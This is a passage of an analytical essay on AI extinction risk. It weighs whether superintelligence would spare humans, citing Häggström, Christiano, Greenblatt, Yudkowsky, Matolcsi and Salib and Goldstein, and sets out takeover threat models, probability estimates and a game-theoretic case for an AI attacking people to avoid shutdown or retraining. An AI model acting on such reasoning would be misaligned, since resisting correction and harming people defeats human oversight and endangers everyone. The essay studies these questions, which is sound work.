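AI could also cause mass death without any plan, if many essential services relied on the same model. Suppose ten countries use ten different programs to run their power grids, and each program has a 1% chance of failing badly in a severe heatwave. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten grids fail is one in 10²⁰. If all ten countries use the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance could be as high as 1%. The expected number of failures is the same in both cases, but if the shared model failed everywhere, no country would have a neighbour with power to spare.

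Sienicki and Sienicki point out that such a disaster does not require an AI to direct it, or even to keep running. One bad decision could start a chain of failures that continues after somebody turns the AI off. Turning it off could also be dangerous. A hospital network might have the legal right and the physical means to disconnect a system but no other way to keep treating patients. Independent backups, and staff who still know how to do the work themselves, would reduce this danger.

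Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim that a cascade of this kind would kill millions. Anyone who does claim this has to explain how each failure would lead to the next and why nobody would repair the damage in time, since engineers usually restore power within hours or days.

Automated weapons could make a small failure much deadlier. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, governments give fleets of drones fixed rules for responding to border violations. One violation triggers a counterattack, which violates another country's border and triggers a further counterattack. Leaders who want to stop the fighting find it technically difficult and fear looking weak. The drones keep fighting even as the people they are defending die out, and the war kills almost everyone. Like the story about solar panels and farmland, this is an illustration, not a forecast. The drones are good at fighting and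 coordinating, but the danger comes mainly from their authority to retaliate without human approval.

### People who use AI to kill

Critch and Tsimerman classify the ways AI could be involved in killing nearly everyone by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. They count a killing as intentional even if the killers meant only some of the victims to die. The killers are human in three of the five categories, and only one category requires an AI that means to kill.

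When a person supplies the motive and the plan, an AI need only supply what the person lacks. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse can begin with a system that follows its instructions accurately. The user still needs a way to act on the AI's help, so restrictions on materials and equipment can prevent a killing even when the AI has cooperated.

Misuse also shows that an AI could be lethal while caring about the people who made it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a highly capable *aligned* AI, meaning one that tries to do what its designers or users want, would be very dangerous in the wrong hands, because a few people could use it to dominate everyone else. In the formula U = G + w × H, w would be positive, but H would measure only how well those few people fared. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that many current alignment methods probably increase this risk, but that the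 increase is not inevitable, because an AI could in principle pursue good goals without obeying whoever controls it.

### From mass death to extinction

Humans would go extinct only when the last person died, even if a disaster had already left too few survivors to sustain a population. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that wiping out humanity would not be easy.

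Sienicki and Sienicki hold that AI could cause extinction without hostility or superintelligence, but they insist that an argument for this must explain why survival and recovery would fail. A simplified version of their reasoning is that

P(catastrophe and extinction) = p × (1 − Q)

where p is the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and Q is the chance that humanity survives it. If p were 10% and Q were 95%, to take made-up figures, the result would be 0.5%. A longer list of ways in which AI could cause mass death is a reason to raise p, but it does not show that Q is low. Sienicki and Sienicki treat harms that build up gradually, without a distinct catastrophe, as a separate case.

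Even half a percentage point of extinction risk would matter. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) notes that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

The routes to mass death described so far tend to become less effective as more people die. Failing infrastructure does the least harm to people who depend on it least, such as subsistence farmers. An AI that depended on power stations and chip factories run by people would stop working when those people died. To kill the last survivors, machines would have to make the planet uninhabitable or keep hunting people for years, and in either case they would probably have to maintain themselves.

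The scenarios in which industry overheats the Earth or solar panels replace farmland meet this condition, because the machines no longer need people. Building such an economy does not by definition require superintelligence, since a vast number of roughly human-level systems with robots might manage it. But if MIRI is right that AI would not stay at human level for long, the AIs running that economy would probably become superintelligent before it killed everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki also say that nobody has shown that current or moderately capable systems could cause extinction.

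### Two meanings of "superintelligence"

Extinction is therefore the threat most likely to require a superintelligent AI. If every superintelligence were friendly, people would have much less reason to fear extinction, though they could still fear mass death. But whether superintelligence implies friendliness depends on what "superintelligence" means.

If "superintelligent" implies feeling other people's pain, or having moral insight that motivates whoever has it, then a superintelligent AI might be friendly, but an AI could kill everyone without being superintelligent. If the word means only great skill at reaching goals, an AI that could kill everyone might well qualify, but its skill would not make it friendly. Someone who says both that only a superintelligence could kill us all and that any superintelligence would be kind is probably using the word in both senses.

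Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the pessimists of a similar mistake. They reconstruct the standard argument for existential risk from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, so the conclusion does not follow. Arguing that feathers are light, that nothing light is dark, and that feathers therefore cannot be dark makes the same mistake with the word "light".

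According to Müller and Cannon, intelligence in the first premise is *general*, meaning that it resembles human intelligence but is greater, and includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. In the second premise it is *instrumental*, meaning skill at achieving whatever goal one has. They compare the first kind to a military general and the second to a foot soldier. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

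Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary descendant of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any person. The real program is harmless because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing people would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could think so far beyond the game would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think the pessimists are arbitrary about which thoughts they allow the machine to have.

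In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent Go player could consider whether killing people is bad, but says it would have to judge this by its only standard, the number of games it wins. By that standard, killing everyone is neither good nor bad unless it affects the games. Häggström argues that greater intelligence would make this machine less likely to conclude that the deaths count against its plan, for the same reason that it makes a mind less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese.

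On this account the line is not arbitrary. The machine thinks about electricity because a power cut would stop it winning, and it would study human morality only if that helped it win. Häggström thinks a paperclip maximiser would nearly always keep its goal, for the same reason that Omohundro's chess robot would not take up checkers. If it switched to preserving ecosystems because they really were worthier, its goal had been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim, rather than simply making paperclips.

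Häggström admits that this reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal. That assumption would be false if the argument from moral knowledge were sound, which he doubts but does not rule out. He concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without eliminating it, and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 100 years at around 10%.

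He also describes a possibility between the two extremes, which Armstrong suggested to him. An AI's goals might change as it reflected on them and then settle at one of several stable points, some good for people and some bad. Developers would have less control over the final goals than the orthogonality thesis suggests, but they would still have to start the AI close to a good stable point. This may fit an AI that leaves training with vague and conflicting aims better than one whose only goal is to win at Go.

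Häggström is more convincing on whether the two premises are compatible. Escaping human control means reaching goals despite opposition, so an AI with enough instrumental intelligence could do it. An AI doesn't need a mind as reflective as a person's to be lethal, though Müller and Cannon may be right that such a mind would sometimes reject its own goals. They concede that very capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe, if people designed or used it badly. They deny only that this would result from general superintelligence.

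There is also some reason to expect skill at reaching goals to improve faster than moral insight. In METR's new tests, models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, and they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America, this is probably because reinforcement learning works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply when success is ill-defined. Success is especially hard to define in ethics. This is weak evidence, since judging arguments is only part of moral insight and models may catch up.

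### What Pearce concedes

Pearce's full-spectrum superintelligence is the clearest example of a superintelligence that is kind by definition. He concedes that an unfeeling machine could still convert the world's matter. It might make "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible, or "dolorium", matter arranged to produce as much misery as possible. It would have no insight into what it was doing in either case.

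Replying to a critic in the comments on Pearce's excerpt, the site's author distinguishes full-spectrum intelligence from *causal power*, the ability to determine what happens. An unfeeling AI could have enough causal power to take over the world, but it could not explore kinds of experience that evolution has never produced. That would be a real limitation if it were studying consciousness, but it would not protect people from being killed for their atoms.

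Pearce also concedes that a benevolent superintelligence need not favour human beings as they are. He argues that a mind which fully shared every creature's point of view would have no more reason to be especially friendly to humans than to one race of them. It would care about everything that can feel, including the animals people eat.

Häggström recounts a similar problem that Bostrom considered. If morality requires as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence that acted on it would convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best use of that matter. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the AI uses a hundred billion other galaxies to maximize pleasure. People could live very well then, but only if somebody had given the AI a reason to accept less pleasure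 than it could produce.

### Could a kind superintelligence protect people?

Some optimists accept that lesser systems can be lethal but argue that a kind superintelligence would stop them. It could find faults in power grids before they spread, detect people planning attacks, and outwit any weaker AI that threatened humans. This is plausible if such a superintelligence exists in time.

Häggström describes how a stronger AI might get a weaker one to change its goal. A superintelligence that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The superintelligence threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser rewrites its own goal to preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser complies, the superintelligence will build and look after a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser complies because this leads to more paperclips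 than refusing. A superintelligence that cared about people could make the same offer on their behalf. Häggström notes that the threat might fail against an AI whose decision-making protected it from blackmail. It would also fail if the paperclip maximiser had become the stronger AI.

The order in which the systems arrive is therefore crucial. Faulty systems that can kill a few people already exist. If MIRI is right, superintelligence will follow soon after roughly human-level AI, so people would not have to survive for long without a superintelligence to protect them. But a commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* argues that if AIs about as good as people at a broad range of skills existed for several years first, the world would be different in important ways by the time superintelligence arrived. People could use those years, and those AIs, to improve their defences, but they would also face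 the dangers of mass-produced human-level AI without a superintelligence to help them.

Even if a kind superintelligence would end the danger from lesser systems, trying to build one as fast as possible could raise the total risk. Suppose, with made-up figures, that lesser systems have a 2% chance each year of causing mass death until it arrives. The chance of mass death before then would be about 4% if developers took two years to build it and 18% if they took ten. But suppose also that a superintelligence built in two years would have a 30% chance of being indifferent and killing everyone, compared with 10% for one built in ten. The total chance of disaster would then be about 33% if developers hurried and 26% if they did not. With different figures, hurrying could be safer. The result depends on how likely developers are to make the superintelligence kind, and the hopeful reply is based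 on the assumption that they will.

Protection could also take away people's control over the future. To stop every dangerous system, a superintelligence would have to monitor the world's computers and sometimes overrule their owners. Sienicki and Sienicki count it as an existential outcome if people permanently lose meaningful influence over civilisation, even if they remain numerous and prosperous. Under such a protector, people might be safe from every other AI but unable to correct the protector if its kindness turned out to be slightly wrong.

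## Would a slight degree of care be enough to spare people?

A superintelligence might keep people alive even if it were only slightly kind or its kindness were slightly wrong. An AI that gives human survival no weight has no reason to leave people any sunlight, but Christiano told Soares that very little follows from this case. He guessed that killing everyone would gain a powerful AI only between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources it would eventually control. If the gain is that small, even a tiny preference for or against people would determine what the AI did.

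Sparing people would hinder an AI mainly by delaying its expansion. Expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guesses that keeping the Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. That is a very short delay for an AI that expects to use the resources of other galaxies for billions of years.

People would readily spend more than a trillionth of their income on things they barely care about. A trillionth of humanity's yearly income is about $100. Christiano thinks most societies would pay much more than that to preserve the environment, avoid killing strangers, or even respect gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

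He still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions of people at about 50%, but he thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause than any of three others. He thinks the most likely is conflict between powerful AIs. A head start of a few days hardly changes how much the AIs can get in total, but it could decide which of them gets it, so each would be under pressure to seize what people need. A weak AI might also kill people to win a conflict with humanity, for example by carrying out threats. Or an AI might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth in particular into a giant data centre.

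### When slight care outweighs the cost

Suppose that an AI scores 1 if it devotes everything it could ever reach to its main goal. Sparing people takes a fraction c of those resources, and the AI gives their survival a fixed value w on the same scale. Killing everyone scores 1, and sparing them scores

1 − c + w

so the AI spares people if w is greater than c. In the earlier example of 100 units of energy, c was a tenth. If Christiano is right, it is at most about a billionth, and an AI that valued human survival at only a millionth would value it a thousand times more than it cost.

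War between AIs changes the result by raising c. If protecting people lowered an AI's chance of beating a rival by one percentage point, and losing was worth nothing to it, c would be 0.01, and a w of a millionth would be far too small for the AI to spare people.

The rule also assumes that a small expense secures everything the AI values about people. It fails if the AI cares about how much of the universe it devotes to them. Suppose that a galaxy full of happy people is worth a thousandth as much to it as a galaxy full of paperclips, and that neither has diminishing returns. If it gives people a share x of the universe, it scores

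(1 − x) + 0.001x

which is highest when x is zero. People do not get a thousandth of the universe. They get nothing, because every galaxy is worth more to the AI as paperclips.

An AI that places a fixed value on each human life can still kill everyone if it stands to gain enough. A reader of Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research imagined an AI that loses one point for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. Killing eight billion people would lose it as many points as it would gain from eight million stars, and the reader thought it would slow its expansion to avoid this. But David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach. If each contains 100 billion stars, this AI would accept a delay of only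 about 14 minutes to spare everyone.

Greenblatt has answered a similar objection by saying that he means a different kind of care. An AI that cared slightly, in his sense, would give up a billionth of its resources to keep people alive, even if that amounted to many galaxies. He points out that even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. An AI with the strong inhibition against killing that Carlsmith hopes for might behave the same way, because such an inhibition does not weaken as the potential gain grows. An AI that cared only about how the universe ended up would be more dangerous.

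Diminishing returns on the main goal would also help. In the earlier version of the energy example with 22 billion units, leaving people their 10 units lowered the AI's score by 10 points. If the score were the square root of the energy the AI used, leaving them those units would lower it by only about 0.00003 points, so a very small w would be enough for the AI to spare them.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to have diminishing returns, mainly so that people could pay misaligned ones not to rebel. For example, an AI that valued money by its square root would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing.

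### Greenblatt's estimate

In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt uses these considerations to estimate probabilities, all conditional on an AI takeover. He calls the post low-effort notes on a very speculative topic. He counts people as dead if an AI changes them without their informed consent in a way they would consider as bad as death.

He starts with deaths from industrial expansion and puts the chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. They might care about people slightly, or somebody else might reward them for sparing people. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough. The AIs might be so impatient that a month's delay matters to them, or several might be racing one another and unable to agree to slow down. They might also never get round to sparing people, as human organisations often neglect aims that would take few resources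 but are unimportant to them.

The chance that small motives exist and are enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He then adjusts the odds in people's favour, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs have a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of their resources, and because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

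He then adds two other causes of death:

| Cause | Chance that a large fraction of people die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| Hostile motives | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | No single figure, but about 25% of people die on average | 5% |

The figures for the takeover itself are conditional on industrial expansion not killing everyone. The extinction column adds up to 24%, which he rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly another 25% to the expected share of deaths. On average, he expects about half of all people to die.

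Greenblatt gives hostile motives little weight because he doubts they would last. An AI might acquire odd preferences about people during training, since its training data is full of people, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably want something less specific than a particular fate for those now alive. Deaths from the takeover itself depend on how strong the AIs are, since weaker ones have more reason to kill. He notes that human coups often kill surprisingly few people. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because coup leaders usually want a population to govern and an AI might not.

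The estimate depends heavily on the figure of 85%. In the discussion that followed, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would be kind enough to want people alive at only about 50%, and said he relied more on rewards from others. If kindness were the only motive, the chance that small motives exist and are enough would fall from 68% to 40%.

The reader who imagined the AI that counts stars put the chance of even slight care at no more than 10–15%. That reader gave only about a 1% chance to an AI acquiring the right preferences in training, because developers good enough to achieve this would probably have prevented the takeover. The reader thought it much more likely that an AI would fill its world with crude simulated humans who praised its work all day. If 12.5%, the midpoint of the reader's range, replaced Greenblatt's 85%, the chance that small motives save people from industrial expansion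 would fall to about 10%.

Levin thinks people would resist an AI that was destroying their habitat, and he expects about 89% of people to die on average if an AI takes over. He thinks a superintelligence would probably kill either almost nobody or almost everybody. Allowing for the chance that no takeover happens, he gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills fewer than 1% of people, a 29% chance that it kills everyone or leaves only a tiny remnant in captivity, and an 8% chance of something in between.

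One of his reasons is that societies tend to withstand an attack until their defences fail and then suffer enormous losses, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals. He also compares a hostile superintelligence to a plane crash. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few impacts are violent enough to kill some passengers and gentle enough to spare the rest.

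Passengers on a plane all suffer the same crash, but eight billion people live in very different places, and many wars and pandemics have killed a large minority of a population. The plane comparison works better for an AI powerful enough to kill everyone many times over. Levin and Greenblatt mainly disagree about whether such an AI would want to kill everyone.

### Is slight care easier to produce than full care?

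In a 2023 question session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need to care about people only "by a very tiny fraction" to spare them. But he thinks getting it to care a little is the same problem as getting it to care completely. He compares this to building a computer that usually runs an old operating system but runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require somebody to write all of Windows 11.

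Yudkowsky's argument about sunlight is consistent with this. The share of the Sun's light that the Earth needs is within Christiano's range, but Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to keep it, just as he expects Arnault to keep his $77. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, Yudkowsky writes, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Even if Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 purchases, he could make only about two billion of them, and there are far more things than that to buy. A superintelligence that used its resources at random would also have far more possible uses for them than it could carry out, so people could not count on sparing them being one of the uses it picked.

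The Windows comparison assumes that somebody has to write kindness into a mind on purpose. Christiano points out that evolution made no effort to make people kind, yet they are. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice?* (2024) reproduces an exchange in which he defines this kindness as caring a little about whether weak creatures that happen to exist get what they actually want. People kill cows for meat, but they would not kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. He estimates that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on such creatures. The only highly intelligent minds we have observed are therefore at least slightly kind, so he finds it strange to be confident that AIs will be a million times less so.

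Soares doubts that people are kind even in this sense. If he could satisfy every fish's preferences for $5, he might do it, but he would rather spend the money helping fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. He wants good things for fish, but partly by his own idea of what is good. In *Niceness is unnatural*, he argues that human niceness depends on so many details of how our minds work that a very different mind would probably develop something people would not recognise as nice.

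Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from about ten features of human history that encouraged kindness, such as trading favours and using empathy to understand other people. Christiano replies that a long list makes kindness look less like a fluke. If ten independent and equal influences each add to a mind's kindness, the total varies about a third as much (1/√10), relative to its average, as it would with only one. A different mind would lack some of the human influences but have others of its own.

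This calculation is correct if the influences on an AI are about as likely to favour kindness as those on people, which Soares disputes. Christiano can point to some influences that do favour kindness, since developers train AI systems to imitate people who are often kind and reward the systems for appearing kind.

Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human kindness while our ancestors were not very clever, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. If kindness kept reducing its reward, the AI would eventually stop being kind. Khursheed and colleagues observed something like this on a small scale when they rewarded a model for harmful answers and its constitution gradually lost its effect. Christiano thinks this is a danger only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. Whether it is depends on the tasks companies choose, and an AI trained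 to run businesses may face more conflicts between kindness and reward than one trained to answer questions.

### Caring about the wrong thing

In the formula U = G + w × H, a small w is useful only if H measures how real people fare. Yudkowsky and Soares expect H to be wrong. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training might give an AI some of what people value, but that people would reliably get a small share of the universe only if the AI had all of their values at a low weight. In their example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty would find the best possible day and repeat it forever.

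They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to protect nature might still remove mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might alter people to suit its other preferences. Even a preference for free people getting what they want could go badly wrong. An AI that granted every wish would end humanity if anyone wished for it. One that gave nearly equal weight to all animals might remake the world to suit nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Another might hold people to the moral standards of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.

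Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations rather than predictions. They are better support for the claim that slight care would be unlikely to give people a wonderful future than for the claim that it would kill them. People could survive living the same day endlessly or living under an outdated morality, though most would hate it.

Christiano thinks the lethal cases are easier to avoid than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. Someone trying to help a weaker species would normally ask what it wanted, find that it did not want to die, and try something else. Soares replies that the danger is often that the creatures accept each change in a series but end up somewhere they would never have chosen. Teenagers with the power to make their beliefs permanent might ruin their lives even without a hostile adviser. This is a serious problem for a species that wants to keep control of its development,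 but much less of one for an AI that is only trying not to kill anyone, since most people can say immediately whether they want to die.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, doubts that concern for existing people would survive deep reflection. An AI might decide that the people who happen to be alive deserve no more consideration than better ones it could create. For example, a language model's ideal human might be a mind better at producing internet text. Christiano doubts that people would give up 99% of their kindness towards existing creatures if they had longer to think, and sees no strong reason to expect AIs to do so.

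The exchange led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI with arbitrary goals would keep people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. Greenblatt would count many of these people as dead, so the two may disagree more about what counts as death than about what would happen.

How much care is enough also depends on what the AI has to preserve. Greenblatt estimates that saving the Earth's environment would take less than a billionth of the AI's resources. Keeping people in shelters while the oceans boiled would use less, and scanning their brains and running digital copies might take only about a trillionth. An AI that would give up only a hundred-billionth of its resources for human survival might therefore keep the copies and let the bodies die. Soares says most people he meets doubt that a copy would really be them. Greenblatt counts copying as death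 unless the person consents or would accept it on reflection.

Even people who kept their bodies could permanently lose control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a sufficiently dominant AI could ensure humanity's survival with a small share of its resources, but it would have to be aligned enough that letting people die out was not an easy choice. Similarly, the post suggests, people would probably not want an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses to disappear.

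### Payment from distant civilisations

An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if somebody else would pay it to. In the simplest version, the AI meets aliens in space who want to buy living humans, or at least stored copies of human minds. Soares finds such a sale plausible, but he thinks people would describe what happened to them before the sale as death.

A stranger version depends on civilisations that built a friendly superintelligence and went on to control many galaxies. They might be aliens, or humans in a world where history went differently. Matolcsi proposes that such a civilisation run many realistic simulations of societies that are about to create powerful AI. If an AI takes over a simulated world but leaves the people there alive and free, and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the civilisation gives it 10 planets in the real universe.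 If the AI kills them, the best it can expect is a server to run on.

An AI that had only just taken over our world might be unable to tell whether it was in one of these simulations. Suppose it thinks the chance is p and wants as many planets as possible. Sparing people gains it 10 planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one if it is not, so it should spare them when

10p > 1 − p

which is true if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. Nobody has to send it a message or threaten it.

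One planet is too small a reward if sparing people also delays the AI. Ord calculates that a year's delay loses about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Rival aliens expanding towards us could raise the loss to one part in a hundred million. Matolcsi accepts that the reward would have to be larger, but thinks enough people would give up a ten-millionth of a future civilisation's wealth to save their counterparts in unlucky worlds.

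Soares doubts this for several reasons. He thinks humanity's success or failure may already be almost certain, with very few versions of our history turning out well. If success required 75 coin tosses to all land the right way, it would happen about once in 4 × 10²² attempts, and the survivors would hardly have the resources to buy one star for everyone else. They might also prefer to spend their wealth on their own worlds. Finally, simulators could reward many things besides kindness to humans, so an AI would have no particular reason to expect a reward for kindness.

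Matolcsi replies that the successful civilisations need only resemble ours, so their histories could have diverged from ours centuries ago. He also thinks an AI on the verge of taking over the Earth would naturally suspect that the descendants of people like us were simulating it. But his proposal depends on those descendants keeping a promise that nobody today can enforce. He admits that, once safe, he might no longer want to give up 10 planets, so he wants to commit himself now. One of his readers argues that the AI could defeat the scheme by running its own simulations after it had won. If the AI expected this before taking over, it would be less inclined to believe that humans were testing it.

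A reward for sparing people would also do little to prevent deaths during the takeover itself. Matolcsi would reduce the reward for each person killed, but he expects an AI to accept a smaller reward if killing people improved its chance of beating its rivals. He writes that it probably would not bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but it might still attack the United States with nuclear weapons if that brought it closer to ruling the world.

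## Can people be safe from an AI that does not care about them?

People depend every day on strangers who care very little about them. Trade, law and deterrence make peace more rewarding than violence. A baker sells bread for the money. A firm that would be glad to see its rival's factory burn down doesn't set fire to it, because the police would investigate. Nuclear powers that distrust each other avoid war because both would suffer terribly.

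They could also restrain an indifferent AI. In the formula U = G + w × H, they work even if w is zero, because they make the AI's success at G depend on leaving people alive. But they would have to do more than they do among humans, most of whom would not kill a stranger even if they could get away with it. Killing would have to make an indifferent AI less successful at G whenever it had the chance to kill.

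### Trading with someone who is better at everything

The case for trade rests on *comparative advantage*, the economic principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky illustrates it in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* with two imaginary countries:

| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
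|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Suppose two countries, Freedonia and Sylvania, each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours and Sylvania needs 50. Freedonia is faster at making both, but its lead is larger in buns. If Freedonia trades 30 extra buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania works 45, and each still gets what it wants. If Freedonia is the AI and Sylvania is humanity, people might seem to be safe however far they fall behind, because the AI would still gain from trading with them.

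Yudkowsky replies that this calculation assumes Sylvania's workers will go on existing. Trade saves Freedonia one hour in 26. If seizing Sylvania's land would save five hours, Freedonia would do better to seize it, unless the fighting used up the extra four hours. He points out that Europeans took Native Americans' land instead of leaving it to them and growing rich by trading with them, because the land could be worth more than its inhabitants' labour.

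A worker also has to be worth the cost of keeping alive. Comparative advantage implies that a worker is worth hiring at some wage, but that wage may be too low to live on. Suppose a horse does $5 of work a day and eats $8 of hay. Someone could profit by hiring it for $4 a day, but that would buy only half the hay it needs. After the car was invented, horses could still pull carts as well as before, but their work no longer always paid for their hay. Their numbers fell sharply, and many of those that remain have owners who simply like horses.

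Soares similarly expects an AI to stop trading with people once it can rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner.

Whether people could survive by working for such an AI may depend on which resource it is short of. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible and is better than people at every task. If it is short of computer chips, any computing power it uses to steer repair robots is unavailable for finding primes. People don't need advanced chips to live, so the AI might hire them to maintain its servers and pay them in vaccine formulas. If it is short of energy instead, it will do the repairs itself because it uses less energy than people do, and it will have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let them starve.

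Salib and Goldstein suggest that a powerful AI might end its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, which would make people worth hiring again. That could help people for a while. But chips run on energy, so an AI that always wanted more computing would also want more energy, including the sunlight people need.

### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, argues in *We Don't Trade With Ants* that humans don't because they cannot explain a job to ants or promise them a reward, not because ants are weak or useless. She estimates that a million ants could live on about $3 of sugar a day and clear the crumbs from the floor of a small cafeteria. Ants could also clean the insides of pipes or carry glue into cracks, and people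 cannot force them to. If people could offer ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the kitchen, both sides would gain.

An AI and people can talk, so this obstacle to trade would not apply. Grace is right that great power does not by itself make trade pointless, but she concedes that ants can do many things people cannot, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them. The AI could still ask people to move out of its way, but if it wanted all the sunlight, it would have no sunlit place to offer them.

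### Why each side might strike first

Even when trade would benefit both sides, each may be too afraid of the other to try it. Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, model this with a game in which people and an AI each decide whether to attack. For people, an attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is people's:

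| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If people leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking, and the same is true for people. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if neither had attacked. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

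The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but Salib and Goldstein give reasons for ranking them as they do. A company that owns an AI with the wrong goals will want to replace it, and the law will back the company. The AI will want to prevent this. Neither side can safely launch a small attack, because the other might recover and hit back. Salib and Goldstein accept that other payoffs are possible, and chose a prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. The model is about moderately powerful AIs, which might defeat humanity but could also lose.

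Threatening such an AI with punishment would achieve little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A law against deleting AIs would give it something to lose, but might not be enough. The AI will obey while people exploit its work only if it gets more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people will choose this arrangement only if they get more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The two sides therefore need more than 4,000 in total, which is possible if a one-sided victory is worth 5,000, as in the table, but not if it is worth 3,999. The AI would also have reason to doubt that people would keep the law, since everything it gained from the law would come at their expense.

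### How contracts could change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as corporations can. An AI and humanity could not rely on a contract not to destroy each other, because after a breach there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. But an AI could trade a vaccine for computing time, and a court could enforce a deal of that size. If each deal is worth 3 points to each side, both will have earned 5,001 points after 1,667 deals, more than either could have gained from a surprise attack.

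This calculation gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting later gains would generally just mean more deals are needed, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. Suppose each deal has a one in 1,000 chance of being the last. The AI can then expect about 1,000 deals, worth 3,000 points in total, which is less than the 5,000 points it would get from a surprise attack. Trade is worth more only if that chance is below three in 5,000. An AI that expected people to stop being useful to it soon would have much less reason to keep the peace.

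Contracts also leave war possible, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack. If future trade is worth 6,000 points to the AI, it should choose peace only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000 points, a chance of more than one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to show good faith by granting these rights early, while AIs are still weak and people have little to gain from it.

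They cite evidence that trade makes people less violent. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in both cases neither side could replace the other with something cheaper, and most of the people involved presumably had some reluctance to kill.

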